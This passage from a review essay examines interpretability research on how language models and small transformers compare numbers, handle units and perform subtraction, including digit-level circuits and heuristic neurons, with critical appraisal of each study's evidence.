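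DistilGPT-2 may have inherited that counterpart from GPT-2. It began training with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, so its layer 4 would have started as a copy of GPT-2's layer 8 or 9. The two heads also have the same index within their layers, as they would if one had been copied from the other.

The match in attention is a correlation, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not patch that head, only two early ones in layers 0 and 1. They ran DistilGPT-2 on an altered prompt and restored one of these two heads at a time to its original output. This recovered 52% of the lost probability for one head and 47% for the other, compared with 61% and 56% in GPT-2. These interventions concern how the start year enters the computation. It remains an open question how DistilGPT-2 can compare that year with later ones using only six layers.

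### Shifting birth years and latitudes

A model asked which of two people was born first has to retrieve their birth years before it can compare them. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They also tested Llama on death years and the latitudes of places. They kept only people and places whose year or latitude the model had stated correctly when asked directly.

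They then fitted a regression that reduces the hidden state at the end of each name to five directions, chosen to vary as closely as possible with the attribute. R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, exceeded 0.8 for birth year, death year and latitude. This result is correlational, so to test whether the models use the information, they added a step along the first of the five directions to the hidden state at the second name. If the direction encodes birth year, the step should act like a change to Messi's year of birth. The step changed more answers than a step in a random direction did, and the difference was clear for birth and death years.

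This is causal evidence that the direction matters, but the team's measure doesn't test whether it acts as a birth year:

effect of intervention = number of changed answers / number of questions

Cristiano was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987, so the right answer is "yes". Moving Messi's year later should not change the answer, and moving it to before 1985 should change it to "no". The measure counts any change, even one in the wrong direction, so a step that pushed every answer towards "no" would also score well. The random control shows that not every disturbance has this effect, but it is an easy baseline to beat, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with any direction the model uses.

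The direction could also contain part of the comparison. The team took the hidden states from comparison prompts, and by the second name a model has seen both names. If birth years are evenly spread, the second person's year correlates at about 0.58 with whether the first person was born earlier, so a regression trained to find the year could also pick up some information about who was born earlier.

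The layers at which the steps worked are evidence against this worry. In Mistral the effect peaked around layer 11 of 32 and had disappeared by about layer 16. In Qwen2.5 it peaked near layers 3 and 12 and also stopped near layer 16. This fits Hindupur and colleagues' finding that the same Qwen model finishes comparing two numbers by layer 15. Changing a value should affect the answer only before the model compares it. If the direction mainly carried the result of the comparison, the effect should last into later layers. Repeating the experiment with flips counted separately by direction would be a much better test.

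### Ordered values without correct comparisons

The latitude results are a problem for the idea that readable values are enough for a model to compare numbers. Llama's hidden states predicted latitude about as well as they predicted birth year, and the questions used only places whose latitude Llama could state. Yet when El-Shangiti and colleagues asked which of two places was further north, Llama got only 56% right with the best of ten wordings, against 50% for guessing. It got about 75% with the best wordings for birth and death years. The intervention on latitude also did little better than the random control. With accuracy so close to guessing, Llama may not have been comparing latitudes at all, in which case an intervention on them would have little to change.

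Cacioli found a similar gap for durations and distances. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct both arranged these quantities in a clear logarithmic order, but when asked to compare two of them, they were right 47 to 50% of the time. Many of the questions mixed units, such as one year and 200 days, and the hidden states for equal quantities in different units were less alike than those for unequal quantities in the same unit. The models may therefore have failed at converting units rather than at comparing quantities. Cacioli planned a version with a single unit but did not run it.

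For ordinary numbers, the causal evidence comes from Cacioli, who steered Llama at layer 5 as it compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The steering changed the probability of the answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, in the predicted direction. That effect is small for a quantity that, on this view, decides the answer, but Cacioli may have used a poor steering direction. It came from a probe fitted to just 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, and many different directions would have fitted those numbers perfectly.

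Training also affects whether a model can use the order. The base version of Llama-3-8B arranged numbers at least as neatly as the instruction-tuned version, but it scored 50% on the same questions because it could not follow the instruction. A model can compare positions along a line, but it still needs components that do the comparing.

### Lines that form from neighbouring pairs

Small models trained from scratch show why a network might learn to arrange items in order. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with about 50,000 parameters to compare 10, 15 or 20 arbitrary items that had a hidden order. The model trained only on neighbours, such as the third and fourth items, and Singh then tested it on pairs that were further apart. To answer those, it had to combine what it had learned about neighbouring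 pairs.

The model learned its training pairs almost at once. Much later it began to order unseen pairs correctly, and at about the same time its item vectors collapsed towards a line. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's position on the line and its true rank reached 0.96. The model was also more confident about pairs that were further apart, as humans and other animals are. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect. A model that compared two items by stepping through the neighbours between them should do worse on distant pairs.

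Singh explains the line through weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Suppose that the model scores item i by its position sᵢ along a fixed direction, and that neighbouring scores must differ by at least γ. The cheapest solution minimises the total squared length of the item vectors hᵢ:

minimise Σ ‖hᵢ‖² subject to sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Any part of a vector that points away from the line adds length without helping a comparison, so it shrinks to zero. A gap wider than γ also adds length for nothing. With N items numbered from 0, what remains is an evenly spaced line centred on zero:

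sᵢ = γ (i − (N − 1)/2)

Two items k places apart then differ by kγ, although the model has never seen them together. Without weight decay, no line formed in Singh's experiments.

In the trained models, the items near the ends were spaced more widely than those in the middle. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour, but the proof already accounts for that and still gives equal gaps. The training loss is a better explanation, because it keeps rewarding wider gaps past γ, though by less and less. Widening a gap in the middle pushes half the items outwards, while widening the last gap moves only one, so the gaps at the ends can be larger.

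Singh describes the findings as correlational, and nobody tested whether moving an item along the line would change the model's answers. The model did succeed on unseen pairs, though, so it had not just memorised each pair. Both the order of items along the line and the accuracy on unseen pairs got worse later in training, and Singh reports every measurement from the point when that accuracy was highest.

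Further evidence comes from *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), where pretraining a transformer on linear regression problems caused it to infer the order of distant items from comparisons given in its prompt. Linear regression favours giving each item a single score, and placing items along a line of ranks requires such a score. The experiment shows that this pretraining produces the ability, but not which internal quantity the model compares.

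### Whether one line serves every context

Language models could in principle represent many kinds of ordered things on one shared line. Singh looked for such a line in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the digits 0 to 9, the months, and words for size from "tiny" to "gigantic". Each set showed some order. For digits, the best correlation with rank was about 0.81, although it appeared only on the second direction of variation because 0 lay far from the other digits. For months, which form a cycle, it was 0.41. The directions that linear probes found for the three sets were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.2, and Singh concludes that each domain has its own axis.

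That may be right, but the test is weak. Many different directions can fit ten or twelve items in over a thousand dimensions, and two arbitrary directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In some middle layers, the digit probe predicted left-out digits less accurately than guessing their average would have. Singh did not intervene on any of these axes.

The same numbers can lie along different directions in different sentences. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared the vectors for 1 to 9 in several contexts. In the comparison context, the number came at the end of a sentence such as "A number bigger than two is three." The ordinal context used "The number after two is three." Other contexts included sums, products and plain quantities. They studied BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics.

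The numbers kept nearly the same arrangement from one context to another. When the team rotated and rescaled one context's arrangement to fit another's, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. But the arrangements lay in mostly different parts of the space. In the mathematical Qwen model, the main directions of one context usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another. The figure was higher, at 36 to 42%, between sentences about the number before and sentences about the number after.

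The direction of the comparison also slightly changed how the numbers were arranged. In sentences with "bigger than" or "after", high neighbours such as 8 and 9 lay closer together than low ones such as 1 and 2, as on a logarithmic scale. The matching sentences with "lower than" or "before" did not show this pattern. The example sentences for both the comparison and ordinal contexts name the number's immediate neighbour, which could explain why the two contexts gave similar results.

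Hu and colleagues found that linear maps could convert number representations between most contexts, so a later layer could in principle recover the numbers' order in any of them. That layer would need a different reading direction for each context, or another component would have to convert the numbers first. The study involved no interventions, so it is unknown whether models perform such conversions. The finding is still a reason for caution about probes, because one trained on comparison prompts may use the wrong direction for subtraction prompts.

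Models may not represent numbers in ordinary text along a single line ordered by size. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, labelled numbers in web text by order of magnitude and studied them in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. A linear probe could partly predict the label, with R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new examples. But the average vectors for the different orders of magnitude needed four or five directions to capture 90% of their variation, and they did not form a clear sequence. Column numbers in tables, by contrast, formed a nearly one-dimensional curve in all three models.

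Bassi and Tomar also broke the Gemma models' hidden states into simpler features, each active on only some inputs. Of the 20 features that varied most with order of magnitude, none rose or fell steadily with it. They then replaced the hidden states' values along the three main directions of variation with those from a number of a different magnitude, and the probe's predictions collapsed. But they measured the effect only on the probe, which was bound to do worse because they had changed its input. As they note, this leaves open whether the models' own output depends on those directions.

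These results are evidence against a tidy number line as a general feature of language models, but less clear evidence against comparison by value. The models seldom had to compare anything in the web text, and Hindupur and colleagues found their single controlling direction inside a curved arrangement. A model can read values along one direction even when most of the variation between numbers lies in other directions.

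## The view that comparison is a collection of digit and surface cues

A model could answer most comparison questions without comparing the numbers exactly or encoding a clean value for either one. Suppose it looks only at the hundreds digits of two numbers between 0 and 999, counting a missing digit as 0, and guesses when they match. These digits differ in about 90% of random pairs, so the model would be right about 95% of the time. For random four-digit numbers, the same method applied to the first two digits would be right over 99% of the time. The near-perfect scores that Bhardia and colleagues measured on such numbers therefore don't prove exact comparison.

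On this view, a model combines many partial cues, such as a leading digit, a rough range or the size of a unit. The cues usually agree, so the answer is usually right. Errors occur when cues conflict or when the model gets one wrong. These errors need not depend on how far apart the numbers are.

### Errors that follow digits

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 that differed in only one digit, in prompts such as "between 121 or 171, the larger number is:". If the model compared noisy positions on a number line, 121 and 127 should be much harder to order than 121 and 721. The errors did not follow that pattern:

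| Digit that differs | Gap between the numbers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 to 9 | 5.8% |
| Tens | 10 to 90 | 3.1% |
| Hundreds | 100 to 900 | 8.1% |

Levy and Geva describe the errors as roughly equal across the three digits, but the rates differ more than that suggests. The hundreds digit has the highest error rate, whereas a number-line representation would give it the lowest. Addition errors looked similar. When the model added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit.

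The order of the numbers could have distorted the comparison results. There are 4,500 pairs for each digit if order is ignored, and the experiment covered just under that many, so each pair seems to have appeared in only one order. If the smaller number always came first, as in the example, a model biased toward the second number in uncertain cases would get close pairs right by accident, hiding the difficulty with close pairs that a number line predicts. Yuchi and colleagues found such biases in other models, so the test needs repeating with both orders.

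The digit circles described in the first section offer an explanation for errors of this kind. Each probe P maps a hidden state h to a point near the digit's place on its circle, and the angle of that point gives the digit:

digit = (10 / 2π) × angle of P·h

The probes were trained on numerals but also decoded the numbers from zero to fifty written as words, with 68.6% accuracy at the best layer, so they were detecting more than the written characters. Levy and Geva also suggest that a model might store digits separately because this makes small errors less harmful. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 if the number is stored as a point on a number line, but it is too small to turn any single digit into its neighbour.

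None of this shows that the model compares numbers using the circles. Levy and Geva tested their half-turn rotations on prompts of the form "x + 0 =", where the model only has to repeat x. They also multiplied the rotated component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, so the edited states were far from normal. A better test would use 9 and 0, which are neighbours on a circle. A model that compares digits by their places on the circle should confuse 120 and 129 about as often as 124 and 125. Levy and Geva report errors by digit position, but not by which two digits the model had to compare.

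### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Units of measurement can set two cues against each other. In 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first quantity has the larger numeral and the second has the larger unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which of two such quantities was larger. They measured how close each pair was with a quantity margin, where r is a numeral and s is the size of its unit:

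quantity margin = log₁₀(r₁/r₂) + log₁₀(s₁/s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, this is

log₁₀(110/1.2) + log₁₀(0.01/1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The margin's sign shows that the second quantity is larger, and its small size shows that the two are close. All seven models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero. The same happened when the team asked which quantity was smaller.

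To find out what the models were responding to, the team measured each model's preference for the first quantity over the second, defined as the average log probability per token of the first minus that of the second. They then fitted *surrogate models*, linear regressions that predict this preference from a chosen set of cues. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close pairs" have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger length is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

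| Cues given to the surrogate model | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths, converted to the same unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Numeral difference and unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of those two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the simple cues together | 0.886 | 0.687 |

For close pairs, two cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, together explain 76% of the variation in the model's preference, while the true margin explains 2%. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the models rely on these coarse cues more than on exact conversion.

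The contrast between 0.76 and 0.02 overstates the case for surface cues. The margin hardly varies among close pairs, so a straight line fitted to it can't predict much, whereas a sign jumps from one value to the other. If a model compared the lengths exactly and answered confidently, its preference would also jump where the margin crosses zero, and the size of the margin would predict that preference badly too. A fair test would include the sign of the margin, which is the correct answer, but the team did not include it. In the table, the same two differences explain 6% of the variation as sizes and 76% as signs, which shows how much the jump matters. Still, exact comparison can't be the whole explanation, because the models get many close pairs wrong.

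The close pairs are also of two kinds. When the units are the same, the sign of the numeral difference gives the correct answer. When the units differ, the length with the larger unit always has the smaller numeral, because metric units of length differ by at least a factor of 10. The signs of the unit and numeral differences then always conflict, so together they don't indicate which length is larger. The figure of 0.763 combines both kinds of pair. Separate figures would show how much the model relies on a cue when it is uninformative.

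The two signs did much worse when the team mixed metric and imperial lengths. For close pairs, R² fell to −0.060, which is worse than predicting the average preference every time. A metre is only about 9% longer than a yard, but the sign of that difference is the same as for a mile and a millimetre. Two signs are therefore not enough to describe how these models compare mixed units, though the full set of cues, which includes the identity of each unit and rough thresholds, still reached 0.636.

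"Which numeral is larger" is a relation between two numbers. If Sasaki and colleagues are right, the model encodes one relation between the numerals and another between the units, but does not combine them exactly. Their account therefore conflicts less with the idea of a separate comparison feature than readers might expect from the word "heuristics".

Their interventions support the existence of these two encodings. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a rotation of the hidden state so that chosen parts of it correspond to chosen quantities. One part was meant to hold the numeral difference and another the unit difference. The team ran the model on one question, replaced the first part with its counterpart from a second question, and replaced the second part with its counterpart from a third. The edited model should then answer that the first quantity is larger whenever

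numeral difference from the second question + unit difference from the third question > 0

When the team made the edit at the last token of the second unit in Qwen3-4B-Base, the answer matched this rule 88% of the time at layer 8 and 94% at layer 16, compared with 50% by chance. The match was worse when the team looked for the two converted lengths, or for the two numerals and two units separately.

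But the rule adds the full sizes of both differences, and their sum is the exact quantity margin. A model that followed it perfectly would never make a mistake. The interventions therefore fit a model that makes an exact comparison in an unusual order, subtracting the numerals, subtracting the units and adding the results. They are weaker evidence for the coarse signs that did well in the surrogate models, because the team did not run a search using only the signs of the two differences. The team could also predict the margin from the hidden state at layer 18. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not single out one mechanism.

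These results are for models that answer immediately. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning first, often converted the units explicitly. For example, given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it rewrote the first as 45.97 mm and then chose correctly.

### Whether close numbers are harder to compare

Sasaki and colleagues found that errors increase as quantities get closer, and Yuchi and colleagues found the same for mixed notation. Levy and Geva found no such increase. The studies used different models, number ranges, notations and tasks.

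The difference in range explains only part of the disagreement. The numerals in the measurement questions ran from 0.001 to 10,000, and the units from millimetres to kilometres, so many pairs differed by factors of thousands. Levy and Geva had few pairs that far apart, but their pairs did vary in closeness. By the measurement study's standard, nearly all the pairs that differ in the ones digit and most that differ in the tens digit are close, while most that differ in the hundreds digit are not. If closeness made comparisons hard, the pairs that differ in the hundreds digit should have been the easiest.

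Notation and task are a better explanation. When two whole numbers differ in one digit, the number with the larger digit in that position is always larger. The model has no conflicting cues and nothing to convert. In the measurement questions, close pairs with different metric units always contain conflicting cues. Conflict increases with closeness in those questions, so the errors may come from the conflict rather than the closeness.

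Ordinary whole numbers could help show whether a model compares values or relies on digit cues. The gap between 199 and 200 is the same as the gap between 200 and 201, so a model that compares values should do about equally well on both pairs. A model that relies on digit cues should do worse on 199 and 200, because 199 is the smaller number but has the larger digit in two of the three places. Levy and Geva's design leaves out all such pairs.

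### The 9.8 and 9.11 error

Some chat models wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.8. Surface cues could easily explain this, since 11 is larger than 8 and 9.11 is the longer string. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depended on the format of the prompt. The model was wrong every time when the question was placed between "Q:" and "A:", but right every time in a plainer format that ended in "Answer:".

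Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the plain format into the question-and-answer format, which corrected the answer. Copying in the other direction produced the error. According to the paper, any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough, seven were too few, and odd-numbered heads never helped.

This is weak evidence about how models compare numbers. Each format's result comes from 1,000 runs of a single question at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats its answer, so the runs amount to little more than one observation. Sandoval tried five pairs of decimals in all. The error appeared in two and the repair worked in one, although the paper says the repair worked for 80% of pairs.

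The paper also contradicts itself. Its introduction says that the repair needs all 32 heads, and its appendix says that the question-and-answer format is the one that works. A table of other models lists error rates such as 95% and 25%, which are impossible with the ten runs per model it describes. The claim about even-numbered heads needs replication before anyone builds on it. It would be surprising even from a stronger study, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

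Llama correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25 in both formats. In each pair, the smaller number has more digits after the decimal point, and those digits form a larger whole number. The simplest surface explanation is that Llama compares these digits as whole numbers, but then it should have failed on these pairs too. The error with 9.8 and 9.11 shows that irrelevant wording can change a comparison, but the cue responsible is still unknown.

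### Neurons for ranges, remainders and equal operands

The best evidence that arithmetic itself relies on partial cues comes from individual neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from about the middle of the network onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of this computation.

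The team plotted when each of these neurons was active across all pairs of operands, and checked which answers it made more likely. Many responded to a simple pattern. Some of the examples they give for subtraction and division are:

| Operation | When the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Subtraction | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Subtraction | the result is divisible by 8 |
| Subtraction | the two operands are equal |
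| Subtraction | the result is below 100 and ends in 5 |
| Division | the quotient is about 5 |
| Division | the quotient is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |
| Division | the divisor is at most 10 |

For 226 − 68, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers that include 158. No single neuron identifies the answer, but more neurons raise the score of 158 than of any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B to at least one type of pattern.

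When the team disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the pattern and by less on other prompts, which supports a causal role for the neurons. The team also compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong. The failed problems had slightly more matching neurons, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. In this small sample, the errors came from cues that were too weak rather than too few.

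None of the types in their classification is "a is larger than b". This absence is weak evidence against a comparison feature, because the study's design could not have revealed one in subtraction. The team kept only prompts whose answer was a single token, which removed every negative result, so a was never smaller than b in the subtraction prompts. A neuron that detected a larger first operand would have been active on almost every prompt, with no visible pattern.

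Division did include cases where a is smaller than b, which make up about half of the valid prompts and all have the answer 0. This helps explain how Pythia-6.9B could score 75% on division and only 4% on subtraction, since a model that always answered 0 would get about half the divisions right. These cases also show that the classification is ambiguous, because the same neuron can be described as a heuristic or as a relational encoding. The procedure would label a neuron that detects a smaller first operand as a neuron for the result 0. Likewise, the subtraction neuron for equal operands responds to a relation between the two numbers. So does any neuron for a range of subtraction results, because a result between 150 and 180 means that a exceeds b by that much.

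In a follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama 3 8B solved some problems as code or as a word problem but failed them in symbols. Copying the activity of the neurons shared by all three formats from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

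That result shows that the shared neurons carry what the model needs to answer. But the copied activity may have contained the answer itself, because it came from a run with the same operands that had already reached the right answer. The evidence that each neuron does the same job in every format is more mixed. The labels usually overlapped across formats, but only 23.5% of the shared subtraction neurons and 24.8% of the shared division neurons received exactly the same set in all three formats. Answers again ran only from 0 to 999, so this study included no negative differences either.

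### Separate circuits for each digit

The cues may be more orderly than "bag" suggests. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B for groups of MLP neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds separately. These models write a three-digit answer as a single token, so any separation by digit must come from their internal processing rather than from having to write the digits one at a time.

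They selected neurons whose activity best distinguished the calculations at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. Then they swapped the activity of one group between two problems. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the units group from the second problem into the first should change only the units digit of the answer, from 578 to 573.

In subtraction, the share of swaps that changed the model's answer to exactly the predicted one was:

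| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

When a swap changed the probabilities, most of the gain went to the predicted answer. This is good evidence that the digits are partly separate, but weaker evidence for small, specialised circuits. In Llama 3 8B, the groups for addition took up an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer. In the 70-billion-parameter model, most swaps did not change the answer to the predicted one.

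Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the neurons in the "bag" belong to these digit groups. A neuron that responds to even results would help determine the units digit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 would help determine the hundreds digit. They found examples of both in the expected groups, but looked at only the 20 highest-ranked neurons per group in each layer. If they are right, the two accounts describe the same mechanism, one in terms of individual neurons and the other in terms of groups, and both fit the errors in individual digits that Levy and Geva found.

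Processing each digit independently is not enough for arithmetic in general, because one digit can affect the next. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, the team copied in a units group from an addition that carried a 1 into the tens. The units digit usually changed as predicted, but the tens digit mostly did not go up by 1. Information about the carry must therefore come largely from elsewhere in the model.

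Subtraction has the same problem with borrows, which depend on comparing digits. The main experiments used only subtractions with a positive three-digit answer and no borrows, so each digit of a was at least as large as the digit below it. This excluded problems such as 523 − 148, where the first number has the larger hundreds digit but smaller tens and units digits.

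## How a small transformer subtracts by comparing digits

A model has to compare parts of the two numbers to find where 523 − 148 needs borrows, and the whole numbers to find the sign. One procedure can do both. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained small transformers from scratch to find out how they add and subtract. By the 2026 revision of the paper, they had 46 models: 16 that only add, seven that only subtract and 23 mixed models that do both.

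Most of the models have two or three layers with three or four attention heads each, and they read every digit as a separate token. Subtraction answers start with a sign and have a fixed number of digits, so the answer to 10009 − 20000 is written as −009991.

### Three outcomes for each pair of digits

Write a above b and compare the two digits in each column:

| Digits in the column | Outcome for a − b |
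|---|---|
| a's digit is smaller | borrow |
| a's digit is larger | no borrow |
| the digits are equal | undecided |

An equal pair is undecided because it needs a borrow only if the column to its right has already taken 1 from it. The column to the right therefore settles it. If that column is undecided too, the next one settles both, and so on. With cₙ for the outcome in column n and rₙ for its settled value:

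rₙ = cₙ if cₙ is "borrow" or "no borrow"

rₙ = rₙ₋₁ if cₙ is "undecided"

The settled value in column n is "borrow" exactly when the digits of a from that column down to the units form a smaller number than the digits of b in the same columns. In the highest column, these digits make up the whole number, so the settled value gives the sign of the answer, minus for "borrow" and plus for "no borrow". If a and b are equal, no column settles the comparison, and the models are supposed to write a plus sign followed by zeros.

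The sign then fixes which differences the model has to write:

for a plus sign: digit = (aₙ − bₙ − borrow) mod 10

for a minus sign: digit = (bₙ − aₙ − borrow) mod 10

Here "mod 10" means adding 10 to a negative result, so 5 − 9 gives 6. The borrow is 1 if the columns to the right need one and 0 otherwise. When the answer is negative, its digits come from b − a, so a column loses 1 when b's lower digits are smaller than a's.

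Because of this reversal, a model needs more than a yes or no for whether each column of a − b needs a borrow. In 325 − 335 = −10, the units digits are equal, so neither a − b nor b − a needs a borrow there. But the record "a − b needs no borrow" would be the same if a's digit were larger. A model that reversed this record to get b − a would wrongly take 1 from the tens and write −000.

### 325 − 129 and 325 − 329

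In 325 − 129, the hundreds decide the sign at once, because 3 is larger than 1. The answer is positive, so each digit comes from a − b:

| Column | Digits | Outcome | Settled value | a − b, mod 10 | Borrow from the right | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3, 1 | no borrow | no borrow | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 2, 2 | undecided | borrow | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Units | 5, 9 | borrow | borrow | 6 | 0 | 6 |

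The result is +196. The units settle the undecided tens, and the resulting borrow lowers the hundreds digit from 2 to 1.

In 325 − 329, the hundreds and tens are both undecided, so the sign depends on the units. Since 5 is smaller than 9, all three columns settle on "borrow". The answer is negative, and each digit comes from b − a:

| Column | Digits | Outcome | Settled value | b − a, mod 10 | Borrow from the right | Digit written |
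|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3, 3 | undecided | borrow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 2, 2 | undecided | borrow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 5, 9 | borrow | borrow | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The result is −004. The last column of borrows is all zeros because b's lower digits are never smaller than a's.

Both problems have 25 above 29 in the tens and units, yet the first answer ends in 96 and the second in 04. The difference comes entirely from the hundreds. A model that subtracts this way can't work out the digits before the sign, because the comparison that gives the sign also determines the digits. If it used a − b instead of b − a for the second problem, it would write 996. Jobanputra and colleagues found that large models tend instead to write the right magnitude and leave out the minus sign.

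### Writing the sign before the digits

On paper, people usually subtract from right to left, so they know each borrow by the time they need it. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained small models to write out these steps before the answer. For 824 − 457, the model first writes that 4 − 7 needs a borrow and leaves 7, then moves on to the tens. With long enough training, the models solved all 25 subtractions in a test set correctly.

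But Kasliwal used only subtractions in which a was at least as large as b. Subtracting from right to left shows the sign only at the end. For 325 − 329, it gives the digits 996 and a final borrow with no column left to take it from.

The models that Quirke and colleagues trained cannot write intermediate steps, so they have to make all the necessary comparisons before they write the sign. Addition has a similar problem, because a pair of digits that sum to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. In 55555 + 44445 = 100000, the first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last pair of digits.

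The team mapped these steps to *nodes*, each an attention head or MLP at one token position. In a six-digit mixed model, one first-layer head compares the hundreds and the tens as soon as both digits have appeared. It compares the units at the equals sign, the last position before the model writes the answer's plus or minus sign. At each position, the head also computes whether adding the digits would produce a carry, which the model needs if the question is an addition.

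After the model writes the sign of the answer, some heads calculate three digits at once, one for the sum, one for a positive difference and one for a negative difference. Other heads attend to the operator in the question and to the sign, which records which number was larger. Together, the operator and the sign indicate which of the three digits is needed. An MLP in the last layer combines that digit with the carry or borrow.

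The mixed model also does some calculations at the first token, when it has seen only the leading digit of a. Quirke and colleagues suggest that a leading 8 or 9 makes the model favour a plus sign. For random operands, the answer is positive about 95% of the time when the leading digit is 9 and about 85% when it is 8. Even a model with an exact procedure can therefore keep a heuristic like those in Llama 3's pattern-matching neurons, and this one sometimes favours the wrong sign.

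### Which models learned to subtract

According to Quirke and colleagues, 29 of the 46 models exceeded 99.99% accuracy, which means fewer than 100 errors per million questions. The error counts they list put 34 models below that line, so the figure of 29 may reflect a stricter cut. Either way, only two of the seven subtraction-only models passed:

| Digits in each operand | Errors per million subtractions |
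|---|---|
| 5 | 3,689 |
| 6 | 2 in one run, 3,889 in another |
| 8 | 1 in one run, 487 in another |
| 10 | 6,672 |
| 12 | 2,175 |

Even the worst of these models was right more than 99% of the time. The two six-digit runs differed only in their random seed, as did the two eight-digit runs. Two layers with three heads each are therefore enough to subtract almost perfectly, but training does not reliably produce a model that does. Of the 15 addition-only models of that size, 14 made fewer than 100 errors per million.

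Mixed models did better at subtraction, although most were also larger, with three layers and usually four heads. A fairer comparison uses a six-digit mixed model with two layers and three heads, which made five subtraction errors per million. It still had an advantage over the subtraction-only models of its size because it began with the weights of a trained addition model and trained for 40,000 steps instead of 30,000.

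Addition may help because the two operations share a lot of structure. In one mixed model that started from an addition model, 40 of the 48 inherited nodes contributed to subtractions with a positive answer and 29 to those with a negative answer. Quirke and colleagues also found this sharing in mixed models that started from random weights, so copying the addition model's weights isn't the only cause. They tried to preserve the inherited circuit by restoring its weights every 100 training steps, but this made the mixed models harder to train.

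### Negative answers and identical operands

The early models did worse when the answer was negative, and they wrote −000000 instead of +000000 when the operands were identical. The team changed the training data to address both problems.

To get more negative answers, the researchers changed some of the questions by adding 1 to every digit of b that was 8 or less. Negative answers can't have been rare already, because a is smaller than b in about half of all random pairs. The models' difficulty with them must have had another cause, such as the need to reverse the differences and the borrows.

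Two random six-digit numbers are identical about once in a million pairs, and a training run used only one to four million questions, so a model would have seen a handful of such cases at most. The team raised the share of identical operands from 0.0001% to 0.6%. For identical operands, a − b and b − a give the same digits, so only the sign of the answer depends on their order. The error suggests that the early models had learned to subtract equal digits but not what to do when no column showed which number was larger.

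After these changes and a similar one for long chains of carries in addition, 60% of the training questions were enriched and 40% remained random. The team made the changes as fixes during development, not as a controlled experiment, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to the final accuracy.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found that examples of equality can also temporarily disrupt comparison. They trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to write >, < or = after two four-digit numbers. One random pair in 9,000 is identical, so a training set of 45,000 random pairs would contain only about five identical pairs. They therefore also built a balanced set, in which a fifth of the pairs were identical and others shared their first one, two or three digits.

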